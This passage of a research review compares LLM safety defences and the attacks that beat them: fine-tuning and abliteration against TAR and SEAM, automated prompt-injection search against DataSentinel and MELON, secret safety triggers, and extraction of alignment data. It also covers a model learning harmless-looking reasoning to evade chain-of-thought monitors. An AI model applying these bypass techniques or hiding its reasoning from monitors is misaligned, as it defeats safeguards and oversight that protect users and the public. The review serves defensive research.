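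Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, released by the defences' designers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to each of three models. TAR did best, though not by much. The released version lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. With the researchers' own version, the average score after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and TAR had no effect on the other two models. The released version was also much less capable, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest.

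The next defence, CRL, reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning (average score 0.26, against 0.35 without it) but made almost no difference against malicious tampering. Booster, RSN-Tune and SDD also left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine did worst overall. They reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to less than 0.1, and the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after tampering.

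This ranking applies to refusals, where TAR is weaker. Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that TAR's designers concentrated on removing dangerous knowledge and reported only marginal success with refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much protection depends on the attack a developer prepares for. Many of the defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers created a weakened attack, with little training and mostly harmless data, and adjusted the settings of two defences to resist it. On Qwen3 8B, the adjusted version of Booster lowered the harmfulness score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

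### Training for longer

Attackers can also simply continue for longer than the developer expected. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that this is a general weakness of current defences. They reviewed fifteen and found that each protects the model in one or more of four ways:

- It trains the model to keep refusing after any small change to its weights or internal activity, as Vaccine and VAA do.
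- It removes useful information from the model's internal activity on harmful requests, as RepNoise does.
- It simulates a short attack and trains against the outcome, as TAR and Booster do.
- It links harmful learning to a loss of general ability, so that an attacker ends up with a model that is harmful but useless. SEAM and SDD do this.

All four safeguards rely on a limited picture of the attacker, and nothing maintains the protection after release. In the first case, for example, suppose a model keeps refusing as long as its weights stay within a distance of 1 from their released values. If each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, the attack reaches the edge of the protected region after 100 steps. Real training steps don't all point the same way, so the attack would take more of them, but the attacker decides when to stop. The developer can't respond with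 more training of its own once it has released the weights.

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples at three learning rates, for three passes through the data, and measured its harmfulness and general ability during training. They deliberately changed nothing else, so the attack did not rely on knowing how any defence worked.

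In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. The attack didn't always damage the model's general ability. For Llama 2 defended with Vaccine, the harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the general ability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

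There were exceptions. The smallest increase in harmfulness was only 0.022. VAA kept Zephyr 7B's score at or below 0.069 throughout, although the defended model was already much less capable than the undefended version before the attack (0.425 compared with 0.664). On Qwen3 8B at the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score with VAA peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker would have done better to stop early.

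The measurements fit the explanation but don't confirm it. Zloczower and colleagues didn't check when a model left the region that its defence was supposed to protect. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over roughly the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defence may have been weak from the start rather than strong at first and then worn down. They also ran each attack only once per setting, tested no defence that works mainly by removing information, and left out TAR.

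### Methods that skip retraining

TAR and similar defences are designed to resist fine-tuning, but an attacker who has the weights can also use other methods. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against two well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning. One edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing, and the other supplies the start of the model's answer. The weight edit was much more effective, and the table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B before and after it.

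| Test set | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, across several models and test sets. The starting figure does not hold for TAR on HarmBench, where the success rate was 29% with no attack. Another table in the paper gives higher rates for what should be the same edit (68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench), so it is unclear how much better TAR did than SEAM.

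The rates also depend on many attempts per request. The researchers tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. Ten variants, chosen for their results on a separate set of requests, achieved 85% of the rate for all 96 on average. One variant chosen at random usually achieved far less, and against SEAM it succeeded only 4% or 5% of the time.

Neither method was tailored to these defences. A reader of TAR's paper would know that TAR covered only fine-tuning, and could have guessed that an edit of this kind was worth trying. But both methods are widely known and need few resources, and Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try them before fine-tuning. The paper would therefore have confirmed a choice that an uninformed attacker was likely to make. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test,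 because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

To defend against their own attack, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), named after "abliteration", the common term for this kind of edit. ART has the same two levels as TAR, but the inner step simulates the edit instead of a fine-tuning run, and the outer step makes the edited model less likely to give harmful answers. Developers can use ART alone or add it to another defence, which amounts to adding one more kind of attack to 𝒜.

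On Gemma 3 1B, adding ART reduced the edit's success rate from 93% to 49% for the ordinary model, from 80% to 64% with SEAM and from 76% to 55% with TAR. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone reduced it from 99% to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning, which still succeeded 77% of the time. Fine-tuning succeeded least often, at 43%, when ART was combined with TAR, and the edit then succeeded 67% of the time. ART also raised the ordinary Gemma model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11% in one test.

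Training against the new weakness helped against it, but attack success rates were still high. Kuo and colleagues did not try an attack designed around ART, which would be the obvious next test. They conclude that a defence has to remove harmful knowledge from the model, because an attacker can recover knowledge that is only suppressed.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who never teaches a model dangerous knowledge doesn't have to remove it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's pretraining data to remove biology text that could help someone develop a weapon. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

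The filter has two stages. The first searches documents for terms from a keyword list and keeps those with too few matches, more than 90% of the total. The second uses a small language model to classify each remaining document as one to keep or remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document that the keywords flag, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data.

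Publishing this method helps an attacker little. The keyword list shows which subjects the model knows little about, but anyone could learn that by asking the model a few questions. Neither the list nor the weights contain the missing knowledge. A description of TAR's simulated attacks is more useful to an attacker, because it suggests which other attacks to try against knowledge that may still be in the model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution. The approach comes close to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle, since it doesn't depend on hiding how the filter works.

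The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. The models had the same architecture and amount of training, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. The researchers then tested the models with questions about the relevant biology, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They left out questions that other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone, because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test.

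The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on general tests did not clearly decline.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. This attacker was also well informed, because the training text came from the same collection of documents the researchers had used to create the keyword list, so it closely matched what the filter had removed.

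Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not change what the filtered models knew about the subject. For comparison, the researchers had given the unfiltered model a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts its internal activity on dangerous subjects. The same fine-tuning quickly undid that defence.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle. Theirs came from a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. Nobody has established how much of that material an attacker would need.

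The evidence also covers only small models that were not trained to follow instructions, and the designers ran the tests themselves. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, designers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while independent teams have found that the best defences hold for only several hundred. *TamperBench* did not include filtered models, so it provides no independent check of this result.

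### Where filtering fails

A model that lacks some piece of information can still use it if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Someone could supply such text by hand or connect the model to a search tool. The model may add little in that case, because the person must already have found the information or be able to search for it, but it could still help explain or apply what they found.

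Adding circuit breaking made filtered models do poorly on the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. It also made them more resistant to some other attacks. None of the combinations of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information in the prompt. An attacker might choose this two-step attack after reading about the two defences, since each step counters one of them, but might just as easily do both for convenience.

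The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would be harder to correct than ignorance. It did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

The biggest limitation is that filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this is because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be offensive or to go along with a harmful request. A model could learn to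 write the rhyme about a colleague's stammer from ordinary poems and jokes.

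## Tests of defences that depend on a secret

Filtering a model's training data protects it whether or not attackers know about the filter. Other defences are secret-dependent, meaning that they weaken or fail once an attacker learns something they hide. How much a leak would matter depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What does the defence hide?
2. What happens when an attacker learns it?
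3. Can the defender replace it cheaply?
4. Can an attacker discover it by sending queries?

As with a cipher, the defender can quickly replace a leaked key but not a leaked design.

### A string that the model must repeat

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt-injection detector whose only secret is a random string. Before an assistant reads a web page or an email, a separate detection model receives the text with an instruction to repeat the string and ignore everything else. A reply without the string suggests that the model followed an instruction planted in the text, so the software flags the text as hostile.

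Earlier detectors of this kind used an ordinary language model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, such a detector wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of attacks produced by automated search. They improved the detector by fine-tuning its model to be easier to hijack, because a model that follows any planted instruction will reliably fail to repeat the string. The training alternates between searching for hostile text that misleads the assistant while the detection model still repeats the string, and updating the detection model so that it fails to repeat the string when given that text.

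Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the weights of both models and the wording of the detection instruction, but not the string. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely. The string had seven characters in their experiments, which allows about 3.5 trillion possibilities if they are letters and digits. An attacker who learned the string could try to make the detection model output it anyway. The defender could then replace the string at once, provided the fine-tuned model also repeats strings that were not in its training data. The attacker's queries should reveal little, because the detection model's reply goes to the defender's software, not to the attacker.

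In the original tests, the detector almost never flagged clean text, and it missed at most 7% of each existing kind of attack. Liu and colleagues also report that it worked against three adaptive attacks, except when the planted instruction asked for the same kind of task as the user's request.

Nasr and colleagues later got past the detector in every case they tried, using their reinforcement learning attack with a description of the detector's method. They told the assistant either to judge the sentiment of a text or to decide whether it was spam, and the attack had to make it do the other task. The assistant did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Their published example does not use the string. It redefines the assigned task instead of openly replacing it, and the detection model does not treat this as a hostile instruction.

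The detector therefore failed because of a weakness in its design, and a new string would not have helped.

### A second run with a hidden task

Another defence, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), protects assistants that use tools, such as one that reads files and sends email. It relies on the observation that a hijacked assistant acts on text an attacker has planted in the material it reads, so its actions no longer depend much on the user's request. MELON runs the model a second time on the same files and web pages, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising them. If both runs try to use a tool in nearly the same way, for example by sending an email to the same stranger, MELON stops the assistant before it acts.

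The second run doesn't include the user's request, so it may reach the planted instruction sooner than the first. MELON therefore keeps a list of every tool use the second run has attempted, and checks each of the real assistant's new actions against the whole list. The extra run roughly doubles the cost of using the model.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with four fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for assistants. MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2% on GPT-4o and from 28.5% to 1.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. It also reduced the share of tasks the assistants completed when nobody was attacking them, from 74.9% to 63.9% on Llama.

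MELON keeps both its design and a key secret. The key is the neutral task, which the defender can change quickly. When Zhu and colleagues reworded this task or replaced it with grammar checking, translation or sentiment analysis, the strongest fixed attack on GPT-4o succeeded between 0.95% and 1.43% of the time. However, none of these attacks targeted a particular neutral task, so the test shows that the replacements work as well as the original, but not that changing the task would stop an attacker who had prepared for the old one.

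MELON's design relies on a second run, and it has weaknesses that changing the neutral task cannot fix. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had evaded MELON, and 73% had achieved their aim through what the assistant wrote, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool use between the two runs, so it cannot catch these attacks.

### What MELON's secret was worth

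Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, first using an automated search with no information about the defence and then with full knowledge of the paper and the implementation. Comparing the two attacks gives the closest available measurement of how much secrecy helps a defender.

| Attack on Llama 3.3 70B with MELON | Knowledge of MELON | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed attacks (Zhu and colleagues) | None | 1.3% | 98.7% |
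| Automated search (Nasr and colleagues) | None | 76% | 24% |
| Automated search (Nasr and colleagues) | Full | 95% | 5% |

While the secret held, 24% of the search's attempts were unsuccessful, and disclosure cut that to 5%. Nearly four-fifths of the remaining protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about MELON. But most of the original protection had gone before any disclosure, since replacing the fixed attacks with a search had already raised the success rate from 1.3% to 76%. (The two teams' tests may have differed in other ways too.)

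The uninformed search succeeded when it happened to find planted text that made the model misuse a tool in the real run but not in the second one. The informed search quickly found a way to do this deliberately. Disclosure may therefore save an attacker time as well as raising the success rate.

The experiment disclosed the design and the neutral task together, so we can't tell whether keeping only the task secret would give any protection. In a better test, the attacker would know exactly how MELON works, but the defender would choose a new task at random for every attempt. If the attack's success rate fell back towards 76%, the random task would be giving some protection. If it stayed near 95%, the protection came entirely from hiding the design.

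A test of one model and one attack method also can't show how much secrecy helps a defence in general. Another model might behave more differently in the two runs, or resist more of the planted instructions to begin with. The result also depends on the attacker. A search that succeeds 76% of the time without help can gain at most 24 percentage points from any information, while a less capable attacker has more to gain but may not know how to use what they learn. Like the JBShield results, these figures don't measure how much it would help an attacker to know how Meta trained Llama to refuse.

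Zhu and colleagues also propose running several neutral tasks at once, with a mathematical guarantee. The software scores how closely the real run matches each of the n extra runs, from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold θ. If an attack's expected score is μ, and μ is above θ, the chance of missing the attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 tasks, a threshold of 0.5 and an expected score μ of 0.7, the chance is at most exp(−8), or about 0.03%. (Zhu and colleagues give 0.018% for this example, which doesn't match their formula.) An informed attacker tries to lower μ by making the real run differ from all the others. Once μ reaches the threshold, the formula gives a limit of 100%, however many tasks are used.

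### A secret trigger in a fine-tuning service

The operator of a fine-tuning service can also make a model refuse harmful requests by using a trigger hidden from its customers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this defence in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*. It adapts the backdoor attack, in which someone adds a few examples to a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a particular trigger appears in its input.

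The service adds a few safety examples to the customer's data. Each example starts with a secret string of 150 random tokens, followed by a harmful question and a refusal. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to connect the string with refusing. When the customer later uses the model, the service puts the same string before every request without showing it to the customer.

To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 11 safety examples and 100 harmful examples of the kind a malicious customer with no knowledge of the defence might use. They counted an attack as successful if the answer did not contain any phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The table gives the attack success rates.

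| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no defence | Safety examples without the trigger | Safety examples with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

The same 11 examples were much more effective with the trigger. The models lost little or no general ability compared with models fine-tuned without the defence. The trigger also helped when the customer's data was mostly ordinary work. With 1,000 examples of summarising conversations and 100 harmful ones, the attack success rate on Llama 2 was 72.0% without a defence, 22.5% with plain safety examples and 10.5% with the trigger.

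When Wang and colleagues left the trigger out of requests to the defended Llama 2, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the trigger to requests to a model trained on the plain safety examples made almost no difference (33.1% with it, 34.9% without). The protection therefore comes from the link that training creates between the trigger and refusal.

A customer who knew the trigger could submit training data that breaks this link. Wang and colleagues say they used random tokens because a customer might guess an ordinary sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant". Random tokens also worked better. Two meaningful prompts used as triggers gave success rates of 7.3% and 7.6% when the customer hadn't guessed them.

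Their main experiments don't include a customer who knows the trigger, so the low success rates apply only while the trigger stays secret. The 26.2% result doesn't cover that case either, because it was measured with the trigger absent, whereas an informed customer would train the model to ignore it.

The trigger is partly like a key. A service can generate a new one for every training job at no extra cost, so a customer who discovers one learns nothing about the next. But each finished model depends on the trigger it was trained with, so replacing the trigger means fine-tuning the model again. Queries are also more dangerous here than with a detection model, because the customer's own model reads the trigger as part of its prompt. Attacks that make an assistant repeat its hidden instructions already exist, and Liu and colleagues included one in their tests.

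### Abilities locked with a password

A developer can also train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In principle, everyone could then use the same model, but only people with permission would have the password to its dangerous abilities.

However, anyone who can retrain such a model may not need the password. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) briefly reviews earlier work and reports that a few correct demonstrations of the hidden ability are enough to unlock it. It also notes that researchers can sometimes reconstruct a backdoored model's trigger, which suggests that passwords may be recoverable too.

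A password of this kind is also hard to replace. The developer would have to retrain the model, and if it had released the weights, the old password would still work on every downloaded copy. A password might be more useful for a closed model with no fine-tuning service, because an attacker could only send prompts.

### Deceiving people who remove refusals

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, proposes a defence for open-weight models. It assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals with abliteration, the weight edit that broke defences such as SEAM. The edited model then answers harmful requests fluently and confidently, but many of its answers contain a critical mistake. The attacker can't easily tell which answers are wrong, and acting on a wrong one wastes time and money.

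During training, software simulates the edit and trains the edited model to give answers with one important detail falsified. Other training objectives keep the unedited model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as before. A second stage uses DPO, with flawed answers as preferred and usable answers as rejected.

Russinovich tested the principle on Qwen3 14B, using a harmless marker word instead of false answers. After training with the simulated edit, the model's chance of producing the marker was 0.5% before a real edit and nearly 100% afterwards. After otherwise identical training without the simulation, it was 78% before the edit and 0.1% afterwards. The simulation therefore ties the behaviour to the edited state.

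He then applied the full defence to eight models and ran a new attack on each. He used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer about chemical or biological hazards had a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Seven models met the targets he had set in advance. For these, 51% to 90% of answers were fatally flawed, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models edited without the defence. For the eighth, Qwen3.5 9B, only 20% of answers were fatally flawed.

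The true effect is probably smaller. An expert who re-examined a sample of answers without knowing GPT-4.1's verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the model had found, but also found many it had missed. Adjusting for the expert's judgements roughly halves the estimated benefit. Russinovich was also testing his own defence.

### Attackers who expect deception

Fool's Gold relies on attackers lacking the correct answers and the original model. Russinovich assumes that they have the released weights and may know how the defence deceives them. If the original model were public, an attacker could edit that instead, and the defence would be useless. All eight models in the experiments have public originals, so they only stand in for a future model that a developer would release with the defence already in place. Neither secret can be replaced, so the developer could not restore the protection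 if the original weights leaked.

An attacker who suspects deception can try to remove it or work around it, but attempts to remove it mostly failed. Five variations of the edit left 91% to 96% of Qwen3 14B's answers fatally flawed, and searching for an internal signal that would switch off the deception worked little better than making random changes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying still left more than half of the answers flawed, because a confident wrong answer gets as much reward as a correct one.

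Working around the deception was more successful on some models. On Qwen3 14B, choosing the best of four answers without a way to check them produced an answer free of fatal flaws at most 18% of the time. Combining details from many answers worked better, because correct details tend to recur while false ones vary. The last column of the table gives the share of 24 requests for which 64 answers were enough to reconstruct a complete and correct procedure.

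| Model after the edit | Flawed answers, no defence | Flawed answers, with the defence | Correct procedure reconstructed, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

On the undefended Qwen3 14B, the same method reconstructed 75% of the procedures, so the defence made a large difference there. On Qwen3.5 27B, repeated queries revealed most of what the defence was meant to hide, which Russinovich calls an important failure. The tests used few requests, and the 95% interval for the 8.3% figure runs from 0% to 20.8%.

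An attacker with outside information does better still. In a related test, someone who could check every critical detail that Qwen3 14B proposed could reconstruct 42% of procedures, up from 4%. Retraining the edited model on another model's unchecked answers reduced the share of flawed answers from 83% to 30%. Retraining it on falsified answers did not reduce the share, so the improvement came from the information in the answers, not from the extra training.

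A classifier with access to the model's internal activity could also identify flawed answers well. However, the filter kept only one answer in eight, and filtering does not produce correct answers to replace the ones it discards.

Russinovich did not compare these attackers with people who had never heard of the defence, so it is unknown how much disclosure weakens it. Someone who suspected nothing might act on the first convincing answer, while someone who knew about the defence would have to check every answer or look elsewhere. The model is a poor source for both, so the deception keeps some of its value after disclosure. The defence does not protect against jailbreaks of the unedited model, which it deliberately leaves unchanged.

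Secrecy about the deception would also put other people at risk, because edited models circulate widely and someone who downloaded one for an innocent purpose could receive false answers stated with confidence. A wrong answer can be more dangerous than a right one. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers seemed likely to increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' flawed answers. Russinovich says any release would need to warn users about the deception, and he has not released a defended model.

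### Secrecy as one layer

The argument for keeping details private is that attacks then take more effort and time. If attempts against MELON were independent, an attacker would need an average of 1.3 attempts without knowledge of the defence, hardly more than the 1.05 needed with it. But if each failure raised an alarm, an attacker's first attempt would set one off 24% of the time without that knowledge and 5% of the time with it, which could help a developer that blocks suspicious accounts.

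Secrecy also makes it harder for an attacker to practise. Nasr and colleagues' search could try one version of the planted text after another and record the results. Against a live service, the developer could see many of those trials. An attacker who knows the design can build a private copy of the defence, practise on it, and send the service only the version that works. Preventing this is probably the main benefit of hiding which defence a service uses, although no experiment here has measured it.

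Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as easy to deploy and able to stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, but warn that adding more of them does not fix the underlying weakness.

Attackers can often succeed without the hidden information, which is an argument against relying on secrecy. Google has not published the details of Model Armor, yet it was one of the filters the search usually got past. The attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each trial, which was enough to make up for the missing details. A service that returned only a refusal would reveal less.

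Secrecy is weaker still because the designs of DataSentinel, MELON, the secret trigger and Fool's Gold are public. A company that adopts one can hide only which one it chose and any key the design includes, and an attacker can prepare for all four.

These secrets also take less work to overcome than cryptographic keys do. Breaking a good cipher without its key would take more computation than current technology can deliver. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure by that standard if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors can break it, even if most attackers would not spend that long.

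## How much training detail is published or can be recovered

Secrecy can protect only the training details that a developer has not published and that outsiders cannot work out from the model itself. How much remains secret varies widely between developers.

### What developers disclose

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has used 100 indicators to score how much major developers of large models tell the public (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score in the third edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release. They were more willing to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks.

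Some of the 18-point fall may be due to changes in the index between the two editions. The 2025 edition scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and made several indicators harder to satisfy. But some established developers did disclose less, or disclosed information late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time. Google released the technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

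The index covers much more than safety training, so a company's score doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn about its model's refusals. To find that out, we have to look at individual developers.

Ai2 and Meta have both released model weights, but Ai2 has published more about training. It has published nearly everything about how it trained Olmo 3, including the safety examples. Meta named the methods it used to make Llama 3.1 safe and released its Llama Guard classifier, but did not publish the safety data. It released Llama 4's weights without a technical report, so an attacker could have full access to the model but little official information about its training.

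Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private. Google has also kept the details of its Model Armor filter private.

OpenAI publishes a lot about its safety procedures but much less about the material it trains its models on. It has described one general method, used for its o-series models, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels of dangerous capability and requires a model at the lower level to have sufficient safeguards before release. It also includes guidance on how the company discloses its safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses severe risks under the EU AI Act and a Californian law on frontier AI.

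OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is the most detailed of these accounts. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. During training it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, but once people outside the company can use a model, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on system-level controls. An attacker can learn from this which kinds of protection to expect, but choosing a jailbreak would require more specific information, such as which requests the safety data covered or what triggers a monitor.

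### What graders see during training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one of OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

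If the graders that score a model's work could see its reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well while behaving just as badly. Anyone monitoring the reasoning would then be less likely to notice the bad behaviour.

OpenAI has not always managed to follow the guideline. The company has reported that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. It found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are difficult to measure. OpenAI published its analysis, which allowed the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to check it. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI.

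This information probably helps an attacker only a little. It suggests that training did not directly reward the model for harmless-looking reasoning. The attacker would still not know which answers the graders preferred, and most users of a closed model cannot read its full reasoning.

The other guidelines that The Indian Express describes also concern training. They include cleaning the training data, penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, and keeping records that a model cannot alter. Another is to use checkpoints from training runs to look for weaknesses in the systems that contain the model. A developer can do this, or run an audit like Yang and colleagues', without releasing the checkpoints.

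### What European rules allow developers to withhold

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can comply by following a voluntary code or by another suitable method.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed developers to giving information about a model to companies that build products on it, subject to confidentiality safeguards, but only encouraged developers to consider publishing the same information. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* says that these companies need a good understanding of the model, partly to meet their own legal duties. The Act requires a public summary of the training content, but a summary can reveal far less than the training examples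 themselves.

The final code, which the unofficial site *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces, also has a chapter on the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to publish summaries of certain safety documents when needed to assess or reduce severe risks. They may remove material that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information if published. A developer can therefore probably follow the code without publishing its safety examples, its reward model or its filter settings.

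Developers are allowed to remove material from the published summary because disclosure can make some safeguards less effective. The removed material could be a filter's replaceable key or details of a design flaw that the developer cannot fix, and a reader can't tell which. The reader may therefore not know whether the safeguard would still work if that material leaked.

### Recovering the training data

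Withholding safety training data does less to keep it secret if the model reproduces it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily reproduce data from the later stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The recovered data included material useful for teaching safety, instruction following and mathematics.

How much data an experiment seems to recover depends on what counts as a match. Suppose a training example asks for a rhyme that mocks a colleague's stammer, and the model produces the same request with a different name and slightly different punctuation. A test that compares characters might miss this match. The researchers instead compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. By a conservative estimate, approximate character matching would have found less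 than a tenth as much data.

A looser test also makes false matches more likely, because a model can write text that resembles a training example without having memorised it. However, the researchers also trained a base model on the recovered data, and it regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance. The data were therefore useful even if some matches were not true copies.

Recovered training data is useful to a competitor who wants to imitate the model, but it is less clear that it helps someone looking for a jailbreak. Retraining a base model on recovered data shows that the data can teach abilities, but not that reading it would help anyone get past the original model's refusals.

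An attacker would most like to know what the safety data left out, but a partial copy is poor evidence of that. Suppose someone recovers a random 10% of the examples. If the full data contain 20 examples of one kind of request, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If there are only five, the chance is 59%. The attacker could easily mistake a rare kind of request for a missing one, so they would still have to test it on the model.

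Recovery of exact text from safety-trained models is also limited. The best method in *Retracing the Past* (2025) achieved verbatim extraction rates of only 2.8% to 6.0% on the open models tested.

The experiments on recovering alignment data covered only open models, so their results may not apply to a closed model, whose developer can restrict customers' queries and filter its outputs. But a developer that releases a model's weights should not assume that its safety data will stay private.

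### Recovering the refusal decision

Attackers may not need the training data if they can work out what the model learned from it. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) tried to copy a model's decision to refuse. They reasoned that a safety-trained model must in effect sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse, and that it might use only some of its layers to do so. They took part of each of five open-weight models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, and added a simple classifier to predict whether the whole model would refuse. This method requires the weights but no knowledge of the training recipe.

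Copies with only 20% of a model's layers predicted the model's refusals with an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that the copy predicted.

That score is less impressive for a model that refuses often. Llama 2 refused 707 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, half of them harmless, so a copy that always predicted a refusal would have an F1 score of about 83%. Small copies also did worse on prompts from a source not used to build them, which suggests they had partly learned the style of the prompts.

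Noirot Ferrand and colleagues then tested whether the copies would help an attacker. They ran an automated search for text that made a copy predict an answer instead of a refusal, then tried that text on the full model. With a copy made from half of Llama 2, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% when the same kind of search was run on the full model. The table shows how much room for improvement each model left.

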